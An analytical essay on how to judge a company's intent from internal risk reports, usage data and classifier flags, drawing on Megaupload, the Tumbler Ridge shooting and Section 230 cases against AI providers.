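If prosecutors treat every internal warning as an admission of guilt, companies may stop writing them. *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, offers some support for this concern. Viscusi gave mock jurors descriptions of companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. The jurors tended to punish a company for doing the analysis, and a company that had put a higher value on each life could face larger damages.

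Ford's comparison of burn deaths with the cost of an $11 repair is the memo people usually cite as proof of corporate callousness, but it mostly shouldn't count against the company. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out that Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator, that it concerned fuel leaks in rollovers across American cars generally, and that the value it put on a life came from the regulator. The jury in the leading Pinto trial never saw it. A California appeals court still upheld punitive damages in that case in 1981, partly on evidence that managers had known of inexpensive fixes for the car's fuel tank and postponed them to save money, which is the kind of decision that should count against a company.

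US courts have disagreed about whether to protect candid self-criticism. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington let a hospital withhold its staff's reviews of patient care because doctors would otherwise speak less frankly. A federal appeals court refused similar protection to a shipping company's routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992). The court reasoned that companies would keep doing such reviews, since preventing accidents also prevents lawsuits.

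That reasoning is convincing for accidents on ships, which a company can hardly avoid noticing. It is less convincing for harms that nobody will discover unless the company studies them. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) argues that chemical manufacturers benefit from not testing, because injured people must prove what caused their illness and can't do so without research. She proposed holding manufacturers responsible for inadequate testing, so that ignorance would cost them money. An AI provider that never measures how often its model helps with fraud is in a similar position.

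In October 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT amended their complaint against OpenAI to allege intentional misconduct. They relied partly on successive versions of OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, arguing that the company had deliberately replaced a rule to refuse conversations about suicide with one to continue them. OpenAI denies responsibility. The parents would have had less to compare if the guidelines had been vaguer or unpublished.

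Meta's experience suggests that keeping quiet is risky too. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. A month earlier, a judge in the District of Columbia had ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover certain communications in which Meta's lawyers allegedly advised researchers to block or limit their findings about harm to teenagers. If that allegation is true, fear of litigation changed what researchers wrote, and the attempt to control the record became evidence.

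A reviewer can reduce the damage by not treating the identification of a risk as evidence of bad purpose, and by asking what the company decided to do about it. Having no risk reports should count against a company whose competitors routinely write them. Legislators can also make risk assessment mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so such a provider can't lawfully protect itself by writing nothing. It can still write bland reports, and a reviewer who finds only those should ask the engineers what is missing.

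## Read the usage data

Emails and chats show what a few people at a company were thinking. Usage data are the records a service keeps of its traffic, accounts, payments and complaints. They show what customers did and how the company responded. Figures don't have a tone that can be misread, as messages do, but it is easy to forget to check what total a percentage is based on.

### Megaupload's accounts

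Megaupload claimed more than 180 million registered users. Its own records listed 66.6 million, and according to the indictment only 5.86 million of them, just under 9 per cent, had ever uploaded a file. Mann took this to mean that more than 90 per cent of registered users came solely to download (*Megaupload anti-piracy case broadened*, 2012). That is probably true of most of them, though some must have registered and never come back.

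The figure is ordinary for a site that shows things to the public. In 2007 the measurement firm Hitwise estimated that only 0.16 per cent of visits to YouTube were for uploading a video. Visits are not the same as users, but most people on a video site clearly only watch. Megaupload's figure would be very odd for a backup service, where an account with no uploads is useless. It therefore adds to the evidence from the advertising and the deletion rule that Megaupload was mainly a distribution business, but it is almost no evidence of whether the distribution was lawful.

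Prosecutors also cite internal reports in which staff ranked piracy linking sites by the traffic they sent. Most commercial websites track where their visitors come from, so doing so is no sign of guilt. But these reports make it hard for staff to deny knowing that piracy linking sites supplied much of the audience. The ranking would be evidence of purpose if someone used it to decide which linking sites to help, but it would support the defence if someone used it to decide which links to check first.

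The records of the uploader "VV", whose account allegedly survived numerous takedown emails, are more specific. His 16,950 files drew 34 million views, about 2,000 each, which rules out personal storage. Megaupload paid him $3,400, or 10 cents per 1,000 views. The rewards programme offered at least ten times that rate for downloads, so most of his views evidently earned him nothing, perhaps because they were streams or because the files exceeded the size limit. The company could still sell advertising on all 34 million views.

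The fact that the account stayed open is therefore more telling than the money. A reviewer would want to know how many valid notices VV received and what happened to other users who received as many. If Megaupload closed most of those accounts but kept his, someone should be able to explain why. If it closed hardly any, prosecutors picked the most striking example of a general policy.

### The 36 films that stayed

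Megaupload's lawyers said that a secret investigation had kept the company from removing 36 of the 39 films in the 2010 warrant. They gave a fuller account of that investigation in a brief dated 16 January 2013, which The Gipster's *Megaupload submits rebuttal brief alleging Government double cross* (2013) reproduces.

The warrant's targets had used Megaupload to distribute films. Investigators asked the court to let Carpathia, which hosted Megaupload's servers, show the warrant to Megaupload so both could help carry it out. The judge's sealing order said that disclosure would jeopardise the investigation. Carpathia passed the papers to Ortmann and Dotcom, and Megaupload collected the evidence. Techdirt's *Unsealed Megaupload Seizure Warrants Reveal Use Of Flawed Logic* quotes Megaupload's lawyer, Ira Rothken, as saying the company "was advised not to interfere". The brief adds that if Megaupload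 had removed the films and alerted the targets, prosecutors might have charged it with obstruction.

Prosecutors replied that no such instruction existed. *Response of the United States to Megaupload's Motion* (2013) points out that Megaupload could not cite any government communication telling it to keep the files. The defence answered that Carpathia had been acting for the government. Whether it was matters for the lawfulness of the later seizures, but much less for intent, which depends on what Ortmann and Dotcom believed. They had just read a sealing order and could honestly have believed they should touch nothing, whoever delivered it. Techdirt's *Megaupload to DOJ* (2013) similarly argues that the circumstances at least supply an innocent reason for leaving the films up.

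The explanation gets weaker with time. The investigation concerned NinjaVideo, a site that linked to pirated films, and US authorities seized its domain name six days after the warrant. Its founder, Hana Beshara, pleaded guilty in September 2011, two months before investigators counted the 36 films still on the servers. By then little secrecy was left to protect. Megaupload might still have wanted to preserve evidence, and nobody seems to have told it that it could stop, but a company can preserve a film without letting the public download it. Three of the films had also gone, which slightly weakens the defence, although users or the automatic deletion rule may have removed them.

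The best test would be to compare the 36 films with the many other popular films for which Megaupload received ordinary notices, with no secret investigation attached. If it had fully removed most of the others and kept only the 36, the warrant would explain the difference. If the stored copies of the others stayed up too, as the account of the removal tool suggests, the warrant probably changed nothing. The company's download records could also show whether the 36 films kept attracting viewers after June 2010.

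### How much of the content infringed

Both sides made confident claims about what Megaupload's users stored, but neither had representative data. In *Holiday Pictures or Blockbuster Movies?*, Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2013) came closest to an independent estimate by guessing links.

Each Megaupload link contained a random code, one of 36⁸ (about 2.8 trillion) possibilities. In the summer of 2011 the researchers tried codes at random and found a file about once in every 11,275 attempts, which implies that roughly 250 million links were in use. Because they chose the codes at random, their sample of 36,657 file names included private files whose links nobody had published. Earlier studies had collected links from public websites, where pirated films are much easier to find than family photographs.

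They set aside about a tenth of the file names, which belonged to Megaupload's own streaming services and revealed nothing about the contents. They drew 1,000 of the rest, and three researchers independently labelled each as infringing, legitimate or unknown. They never opened the files, to protect users' privacy. They took a name such as "South.Park.S13E13.avi" as a sign of infringement, and "DSC00318.JPG", the kind of name a camera assigns, as a sign of a personal photograph. A file counted as infringing or legitimate only if all three agreed.

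Researchers classified 31 per cent of the files on Megaupload as infringing and 4.3 per cent as legitimate, but could not classify the other 65 per cent. The true infringing share could therefore lie anywhere from 31 to about 96 per cent. Foreign-language names made some files hard to classify. So did pornography, because a clip might be a pirated copy or the studio's own advertisement.

The researchers also labelled files from Undeadlink, a service that re-uploaded files to Megaupload whenever the originals disappeared. They expected nearly all of these to infringe, since 78 per cent of the clicks on Undeadlink's links came from known piracy sites. Their method classified 79 per cent of the files as infringing, so it probably misses at least a fifth of infringing files even where the names are fairly clear. If it missed the same share at Megaupload, the estimate there would rise from 31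 per cent to about 39. But split files could make the estimate too high. Pirates often split a film into pieces, and such pieces made up about 36 per cent of the Megaupload sample. The researchers joined the pieces together for the other hosts but not for Megaupload, where a random sample would rarely include every piece, so one pirated film could count many times.

Megaupload still had the second-highest legitimate share of the five hosts in the study. At Wupload, which had opened only months before, the researchers classified 79 per cent of uploads as infringing and 0.1 per cent as legitimate. They warn against ranking hosts this way because they collected the data differently at each one. But several competitors looked worse than Megaupload, which counts against the claim that it was uniquely devoted to piracy.

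Lauinger and colleagues estimated that the shutdown took at least 10.75 million legitimate files offline. They applied the 4.3 per cent to all 250 million links, including the streaming files they had set aside. Without those files, the figure is about 9.6 million. That is still a very large number of lawful files, but whether it would count as substantial use depends on the point that divided Justices Ginsburg and Breyer.

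The answer also depends on whether one counts uploads or downloads. In Disney's lawsuit against Hotfile, another file host, an expert for the studios sampled 1,750 files, weighted by how often people downloaded them, and a copyright lawyer opened each one. They estimated that 90.2 per cent of daily downloads were highly likely to infringe. If a site holds a hundred family videos, each downloaded five times, and one pirated film downloaded 10,000 times, the film is about 1 per cent of the files but 95 per cent of the downloads. A reviewer should count downloads to learn what earned a host its advertising income, but files and their owners to learn whom a shutdown would hurt.

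### What AI providers record

AI providers can usually learn more about misuse than a file host can, because their customers describe what they want. A provider typically records each request and reply, the time, the account, payment details and network address, and whether a safeguard intervened. It can learn less when the customer is a deployer, because ten thousand people using the deployer's app may appear in the provider's records as one busy account.

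No company can have its staff read millions of conversations a day, so providers use classifiers, models that score how likely each exchange is to break a rule. Engineers train them on examples of harmful and harmless text and set a threshold score above which the system flags or blocks the exchange. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent customers. Lauinger's team had the same problem with file names, and most of their attempts to automate the labelling produced too many false alarms. Modern classifiers are much better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that an improved system blocked only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

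Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool for finding patterns of use that a classifier's trainers didn't think to look for. A model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only the remaining groups. Anthropic used the tool to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search rankings, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. It also learned that its classifiers had been flagging people who wanted help with their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

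Such summaries could show a reviewer roughly how common each kind of use is without exposing private conversations. They are less suited to detecting rare misuse, because a small group may fall below the privacy threshold and be left out of the results. A company that offers them as proof that nobody uses its product for some harmful purpose should state the minimum group size they report.

### What the misuse reports leave out

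Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool against about thirty targets. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its February 2026 report describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user later returned for help editing reports on the campaign.

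These reports are decent evidence of good faith, since a company that wanted such customers would gain little by exposing them. But each company chooses which cases to report and can leave out embarrassing ones. The reports also lack the figures most useful for judging intent: what share of all requests were harmful, how much the banned customers had paid, and how many accounts stayed open after being flagged. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts and appeals, but a total can rise because misuse increased or because enforcement improved.

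The same ambiguity affects counts of reports of child sexual abuse material. US companies must report such material to a national clearing house when they know of it. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Between those periods it gained many users, added ways to upload images and improved its detection, so the nearly eightyfold rise can't be read as a rise in abuse, just as a count of zero could mean only that a provider had stopped looking.

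Providers can publish rates when they choose to. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and cautioned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement could change the result considerably. This measures distress rather than misuse, but the same method would work for fraud. In its October report on fraud, OpenAI said only that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how many people used ChatGPT to commit scams.

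Anthropic gave much fuller numbers in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic was the victim in that case, and outsiders could reasonably ask for the same detail when the victims are other people.

### One detector, two services

A reviewer has to understand a statistical problem with small shares of very large totals before using any of these figures. As an invented example, suppose that Service A, a general assistant, and Service B, a small image tool, both use a detector that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

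| Per day (invented figures) | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful share | 0.01% | 60% |
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 9,900 | 11,880 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 999,900 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1% | Over 99% |

The two services receive similar numbers of harmful requests, but A would lose little of its business if all its harmful users left, whereas B would lose most of its. A newspaper that counted only harmful requests would treat the two alike. That may be fair from the victims' point of view, but the count is badly misleading as evidence of intent.

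The flags mislead in the opposite direction. Service A's system flags about a million requests a day. If its staff ban a few thousand accounts, a prosecutor could say that the company ignored more than 99 per cent of its own warnings. But about 99 per cent of those warnings were wrong, and a company that acted on all of them would punish a hundred innocent requests for each harmful one. At B, where nearly every flag is correct, ignoring them is much harder to excuse. (Whether a flag that no person has read amounts to knowledge is a separate question.)

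A better detector helps but doesn't remove the problem. If A's system wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, about 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. If A instead kept its existing detector and added a different one with the same error rates to check everything the first had flagged, nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, provided the two made independent mistakes. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors may wrongly flag a nurse's question about lethal doses.

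Even the harmful share is hard to measure at A. An analyst can estimate it by taking the flagged share, subtracting the false-flag rate, and dividing by the difference between the detector's catch rate and its false-flag rate:

harmful share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For A this is (1.0098% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), which gives the correct 0.01 per cent. If the analyst believes the false-flag rate is 0.99 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the estimate doubles to about 0.02 per cent, or 20,000 harmful requests a day. If the analyst believes it is 1.01 per cent, the estimate falls slightly below zero. The same errors would change B's estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A provider like A should therefore have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged requests, and publish a range instead of a single figure.

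### Figures that help to show intent

The harmful share separates A from B better than any count, but it is easy to manipulate. If B added a free spelling checker that handled 1.18 million harmless requests a day, its harmful share would fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent even if every abuser stayed. B could also define harm so narrowly that most of its images no longer qualified. A reviewer should calculate the share separately for each feature and have someone outside the company label the sample. Even then, a high share does not prove purpose, because abusers sometimes take over a product that its makers built for something else.

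The share of revenue from harmful use is better evidence of motive, but nobody has published that figure for Megaupload. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Prison for Megaupload pair*, the judge who sentenced Ortmann and van der Kolk described their key roles in attracting infringing uploads and users who would pay for subscriptions to view them. She was relying on a police summary that the two men had accepted. Data on what customers did just before they subscribed would be more direct evidence. If most of them had just reached the 72-minute limit in a pirated film, the company was in effect charging them to watch the rest of it.

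An AI company can hide harmful income by selling everything for one monthly fee or by serving its worst customers through a reseller. Flat fees are also common among honest companies, such as Cox. When a company charges a flat fee, the reviewer can ask how many customers cancelled after a safeguard blocked the harmful use. Many cancellations would show that the company had depended on those customers. If the company then removed the safeguard, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than the dependence.

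Keeping repeat offenders as customers is good evidence that a company tolerates abuse, but only if someone has confirmed the offences. With a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, a novelist who sends 1,000 harmless requests should expect about ten flags, and she would look like a persistent abuser on a list of frequently flagged accounts. Companies can also make their figures look better by closing many small accounts and sparing the large ones, by letting banned customers return under a new email address, or by never confirming offences. It helps to match payment cards across accounts and to check what share of confirmed harmful requests came from accounts with an earlier confirmed offence. A deployer with a million users will have some repeat abusers among them, so it is fairer to judge deployers by whether they acted on the cases the provider sent them.

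A company's response to notice is probably the most useful evidence, because everyone can agree on the date it learned of a problem. The reviewer compares harmful use before and after that date, ideally against similar misuse that nobody had reported. A provider can game this comparison by blocking the exact phrases in the complaint but not obvious synonyms, or by tightening a filter until reporters lose interest and then loosening it. Records covering several months would expose both tactics. An honest company can also look bad for a while, because a new detector finds more misuse in its first weeks even if the real amount is falling.

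| Figure | Innocent reason for a bad result | How a company can disguise it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | Abusers took over a lawful product | Add harmless traffic or narrow the definition | Separate figures for each feature, labelled by outsiders |
| Revenue from harmful use | Abusers happen to be heavy users | Charge flat fees or sell through a reseller | Cancellations after a safeguard is added |
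| Repeat offenders kept | False flags, or one account with many users | Ban small accounts, let banned customers return | Confirmed offences, matched by payment card |
| Change after notice | Better detection finds more misuse | Block only the reported examples | Several months of records |

None of these figures proves purpose on its own. B might have a high harmful share because it is new and its founders are naive. But if 60 per cent of its use is still harmful six months after a detailed complaint, most of its income comes from that use, and the heaviest abusers still have their accounts, naivety is a much weaker explanation. A service with a high harmful share will usually also earn more from harm, so a reviewer shouldn't multiply the figures' likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

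### Short retention and missing logs

A company that keeps no records can't produce any of these figures, but it is usually unfair to assume that it had something to hide. European data-protection law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and many customers, such as hospitals and law firms, insist on prompt deletion. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept business customers' API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and let approved customers choose no retention. When Anthropic flagged an exchange for breaking its rules, it kept the exchange for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Keeping flagged material longer than the rest is a sensible compromise, because it preserves the history of repeat offenders without storing everyone's conversations.

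Short retention periods can also lead to legal disputes. In May 2025 a judge in the news publishers' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The publishers wanted these conversations because some might contain copies of their articles. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises. Its duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. OpenAI's deletion policy predated the order and applied to everyone, so it was weak evidence that the company was trying to destroy proof.

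US civil procedure draws a similar line between carelessness and intent. If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them.

When a provider changes its retention policy and which data it deletes are therefore more revealing than how long it keeps data. A provider that has always deleted everything after 30 days is hard to criticise on this ground. A provider that shortens the period a week after its first subpoena needs a good explanation, and so does one that keeps two years of detailed records for its sales team but discards abuse reports overnight. The company with the sales records evidently doesn't delete data out of concern for privacy. If its staff also believed that the abuse reports would confirm widespread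 misuse, discarding them unread begins to look like wilful blindness.

Outsiders can recover some of the missing information. Payment processors know how many customers disputed a charge, and web-measurement firms can estimate which sites send visitors to a service. Researchers could estimate how many sexual images xAI's chatbot Grok produced in early 2026 because it posted them publicly. Most AI conversations are private, so for other products a reviewer may have to open test accounts, repeatedly break a rule in a harmless way, and record how long each account stays open.

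## Allow for what an AI provider sees and produces

Megaupload could see much of what its customers stored. The company could open the files on its servers, its staff could search them through an internal database, and van der Kolk could tell that an uploader's account held copied DVDs. But he often couldn't tell from a file whether the uploader had permission to share it. Some people overlook this access when they argue that Megaupload is a poor guide to AI companies because a file host only stores what customers give it, whereas an AI provider sees everything.

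An AI provider often lacks the same kind of fact. It can recognise some illegal output on sight, but whether much of the other output is illegal depends on information from outside the conversation.

| What the customer asks for | What decides whether it is harmful | Who can say |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic sexual image of an identifiable child | Nothing further | Anyone who sees it |
| A nude picture made from a photograph of a woman | Whether she consented | The woman |
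| A program that breaks into a named company's network | Whether the company hired the customer to test it | The company |
| An email that imitates a bank | Whether it is for fraud or for staff training | The customer, and any employer who ordered the training |
| A detailed account of a school shooting | Whether it is fiction or a plan | The customer |

AI providers have one advantage over file hosts in that their customers explain what they want. These explanations are more reliable when they are incriminating. A man who types that the woman in the photograph is his former girlfriend and would be furious has little reason to make it up, but if he types that she agreed, he may simply have learned that saying so gets him the picture. Conversations can therefore give a provider specific knowledge of wrongdoing fairly easily, but they seldom give it good reason to believe that a customer is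 innocent.

### Models, classifiers and people

When people say that a provider "sees" a request, they may mean that its model processed the text, that a classifier flagged it, or that an employee read it. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, so only the employee's reading clearly counts as the company's knowledge. A California case has tested whether the other two do.

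In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors sued Meta after clicking on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a fraudulent share scheme. One advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, offering stock tips in a WhatsApp group. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a claim of aiding and abetting fraud go forward. He accepted that knowing there is fraud on a platform is different from knowing about a particular fraud, but he thought this advertisement was so absurd that if it had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that the company knew it was fraudulent.

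Meta answered that software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. He added that Meta might have acquired knowledge even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI advertising tool for an ad featuring a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits, a request that only a model had processed at that point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his remarks about the tool.

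Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that the judge raised the question of when a machine knows something but hardly discussed it. Goldman adds that if the judge meant instead that automating a review is wilful blindness, he didn't justify that either. The objection is sound, because if a company knew whatever its model had processed, every AI provider would know everything its customers typed, and knowledge would no longer help distinguish one provider from another.

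Seeborg still had a reasonable concern that a company shouldn't automatically escape the knowledge a clerk would have had by replacing the clerk with software. One way to meet this concern is to ask what the software's results meant to the people who ran it. If staff knew that a certain score almost always indicated fraud, and the system sent them a list of accounts with that score, they knew a good deal about those accounts. Staff learned nothing from a score that none of them looked at or could interpret.

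Even what humans know may be scattered among a company's employees. A moderator may know that an account posts scams, while a sales manager knows only how much the account spends. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, because it could combine several people's innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind that none of them had. The second approach is safer for judging purpose, since a company can hardly have intended something if nobody in it had connected the facts. It would be different if a manager had kept the two employees apart so that nobody would connect them.

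### What counts as wilful blindness

The two-part test for wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a case about a deep fryer. The French company SEB held a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. According to Day Pitney's *The Supreme Court Retools the Test for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the American company Sunbeam commissioned a similar one from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the product infringed any patents but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he found no infringement.

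The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak but still ruled against the company, because a jury could find that it believed a patent probably existed and took steps to avoid finding out. The Court described a wilfully blind defendant as one who "can almost be said to have actually known" (quoted in the 271 Patent Blog's *SCOTUS*, 2011).

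A classifier's flags can satisfy the first part of this test at one company and fail it at another, depending on what share of them are correct. At a large general assistant where one flag in a hundred is correct, a flag doesn't give anyone reason to believe that a particular customer is probably breaking the law. At a small image tool where 99 in a hundred are correct, a flag does give staff reason to believe this, provided they know how accurate the flags are. The staff must also actually believe it.

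The second part requires a deliberate step to avoid confirmation. Telling reviewers to skip the flags on the largest accounts may count as one, but failing to read a million flags a day doesn't, even if the company should have hired more reviewers. The nearest equivalent of Pentalpha's uninformed lawyer would be outside auditors hired to look for abuse and given access to every product except the one the company's staff suspect.

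### The account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school and herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's detection system flagged her account for "furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and some thought the danger was real. The company closed the account without contacting the police, and she later opened a second one.

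The model had processed her messages, the detection system had flagged them and employees had discussed them, so OpenAI knew what she had written. It is much less clear whether it knew what she would do. The company said her account did not meet its threshold for a referral, but press reports differ on the wording of that threshold. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, and The Decoder as a "credible and imminent risk". A believable plan for an attack eight months away would meet the first version but not the second. A court would want to see the wording staff had in June 2025, to judge whether managers had applied the rule or found a reason not to.

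Victims and families suing in California allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it to protect OpenAI's reputation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that British Columbia alleges in its own suit that leaders rejected an internal recommendation.

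*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town and that the company says it would refer the same account to the police today. This is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed in 2025, because a company that had made an honest misjudgement would also apologise and change its rule after eight people had died.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes the claims as negligence. The complaints also allege that OpenAI treated real-world deaths as an acceptable consequence, which would be recklessness if true. Proving wilful blindness would require evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought an attack was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. The reported facts don't suggest that OpenAI wanted an attack. Banning the account is some evidence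 that it didn't, though a ban does little if the customer can register again.

Hindsight also makes the flag look like stronger evidence than it may have been. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the same team closed 500 accounts that year over similar messages and that one of the 500 customers went on to attack somebody. The risk that any one of these customers would attack was then 0.2 per cent, which is far too low to say that OpenAI knew an attack was coming. A risk of that size might still justify calling the police, because a call takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. OpenAI may therefore have made a bad decision without a guilty state of mind.

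In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. In early December a federal judge in California ordered the conversations made public, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also ordered most of the redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT was helping to plan murders. If the records support his claim, OpenAI's own system helped the customer it failed to report.

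### Who makes the harmful item

Megaupload was not accused of making the films on its servers, but an AI provider's computers generate the picture or the program, so the provider may have committed the wrong itself. In a civil copyright case this can make intent irrelevant, since a direct infringer is liable even for an honest mistake.

Providers can reply that the customer makes the item. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a cable subscriber who pressed "record" made the copy, even though the recorder was on the cable company's premises. The comparison is imperfect because the subscriber chose an existing programme, whereas a customer who types ten words into an image generator has chosen very little of what appears in the picture.

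Courts have begun to decide similar points for other AI products. Techdirt's *Liability stories* describes a Munich ruling that treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content, and the company as a direct infringer, after the summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. The US Ninth Circuit held in summer 2026 that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a person does the "accessing" under federal hacking law, though Techdirt's *Negligence stories* points out that the hard part is deciding which person.

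The fact that a provider's system made an item is weaker evidence of the provider's purpose than it first appears. Nobody at the company chose to produce that particular picture, and a general image generator will produce millions of pictures that its makers would dislike. But employees did choose the training data, the tuning and the standing instructions, so a reviewer can learn something about the company's purpose from what the system adds to a request.

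A Reuters journalist tried this with Meta's advertising tool. He asked for an advertisement offering returns of 10 per cent a week, and the tool added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg called the added language patently fraudulent and "all Meta". This is a little unfair to Meta, because the journalist supplied the impossible promise (10 per cent a week would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year) and the tool added sales talk that also appears in honest advertisements. The result would have been more damaging if he had asked for an advertisement for a savings account and the tool had added the 10 per cent.

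A reviewer can run the same experiment on any product by making mild requests and recording how often the output is worse than the request. If a photo editor often undresses women when asked to improve the lighting, the problem comes partly from the editor itself. To show purpose, the reviewer would still need evidence that someone at the company trained the editor to do this, or noticed it and kept it to please customers.

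### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and sex trafficking, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes. Section 230 therefore could not have helped Dotcom, and it wouldn't help an AI company charged with a federal crime. It matters for claims under state law, such as fraud, negligence and defamation.

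Section 230 defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A chatbot's maker seems to fit that description. According to Brown in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*, Christopher Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees that it doesn't cover AI output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, GZERO Media reports. Neither man's view binds a court. Senator Josh Hawley tried to settle the question with a bill that would have denied AI companies the law's protection, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

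So far, *Bouck* and its companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, show most clearly where a court might draw the line. Seeborg decided both cases, which concerned fraudulent share advertisements, on the same day. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case because scammers had written every word. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false statements, and he refused to apply Section 230.

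Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticise the *Bouck* ruling, argue that a generative tool is as neutral as an algorithm for spreading advertisements, because its output depends on the customer's input and it works the same way for honest and dishonest customers. This is a good argument about intent, because a company that gives everyone the same tool has not singled out criminals for help. Twitter won in *Taamneh* largely for that reason. The argument is weaker for Section 230, where the dispute is over who created the words, because a company can treat all its customers alike and still be the author of what its tool writes.

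*Bouck* doesn't settle much. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the judge assumed the allegations were true and that his decision binds no other court. In June he dismissed the case on another ground. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write false statements. If it had, and those statements led people to buy shares, the suit was in substance about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars class actions of that kind under state law. In July another judge in the same court followed him in two similar cases.

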